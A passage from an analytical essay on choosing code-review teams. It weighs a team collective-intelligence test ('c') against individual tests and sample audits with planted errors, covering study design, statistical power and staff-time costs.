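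Each person would first take a short intelligence test and a test of software security knowledge, so that researchers could check whether c adds anything to these simpler tests. The teams would then take a c test. A few weeks later, so that one bad day couldn't affect both results, the same teams would audit 120 code changes, 40 of them with planted errors. Members would submit individual lists of faults before discussing them, and whoever scored the audits wouldn't know the teams' earlier results.

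Forty errors should be enough to measure differences between teams reasonably well. If true catch rates average 60% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a test with 40 unrelated errors has a reliability of about 0.64. If the standard deviation is only five points, the reliability falls to about 0.30 and the researchers would need many more errors, although a company's choice of team would also matter less.

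The main result to report is c's incremental validity, the variance in catch rates and sensitivity that it explains beyond what the individual tests explain. Detecting it requires a larger sample than detecting the simple correlation. If c explains an extra 4.4 percentage points of variance, as in the more favourable example above, a study with 114 teams would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require roughly 160 teams, or 480 people.

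The researchers should also publish their analysis plan in advance and include a second audit of different material, such as AI-written medical summaries. If code audit results predict performance on the medical summaries better than c does, a company would be better off with a sample audit than a test of c, even when the team's work is about to change.

### What each option costs

A sample audit is a short trial of the real job. If it used 120 changes, 40 of them with planted errors, as in the study, and each member spent five minutes on each change, a team of three would need 30 hours, or ten per person. Preparing the material might take 80 hours, at one hour per planted error and half an hour to check each sound change. Testing five candidate teams would then take 230 hours, including preparation.

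The c test takes far less time. Testing five teams of three would take about 23 person-hours, based on the 90-minute sessions that Engel and colleagues ran. Individual tests take even less time. The one that Rowe and colleagues used takes 15 minutes, or about four person-hours for 15 people.

Nobody has measured how well a sample audit predicts a team's later catch rate. If the company measured that rate with another 40 planted errors, noise alone would limit the correlation between the two scores to about 0.64. The sample audit and the job may also require different abilities. If teams' true abilities on the two correlate at 0.5 to 0.8, their scores would correlate at 0.32 to 0.51.

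| Method | Staff time | Assumed correlation with job performance | Expected gain in standard deviations | Measures the catch rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tests, choosing the top three of 15 people | 4 hours | 0.06 to 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.64 | No |
| c test, choosing the best of five teams | 23 hours | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.47 | No |
| Sample audit, choosing the best of five teams | 230 hours | 0.32 to 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.59 | Yes |

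On these figures, the c test is hard to justify, because individual tests take about a sixth of the time and could produce a larger gain. The sample audit takes ten times as long as the c test, and if teams' abilities in the sample and on the job correlated at less than about 0.41, it would predict performance no better than a c test whose correlation with performance was 0.26. But only the sample audit also lets the company estimate how many errors its chosen team is likely to miss. The company could save time by using individual tests to draw up a shortlist, then giving a sample audit to two or three teams. It could also plant errors in ordinary work, so that the hours its programmers spend reviewing aren't wasted.

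The full study would take too much staff time for one company. With 114 teams, it would take about 4,100 person-hours before the second audit, roughly 18 times as many as sample audits for five teams. With 160 teams, it would take about 5,700. A research institute could justify this if many organisations used the results. Each company that replaced a five-team sample audit with a c test would save about 207 person-hours, so the 160-team study would save as much time as it took once about 28 companies had done so, provided that the c test chose teams equally well. Those companies would still have to plant errors to find out how many their chosen teams miss.
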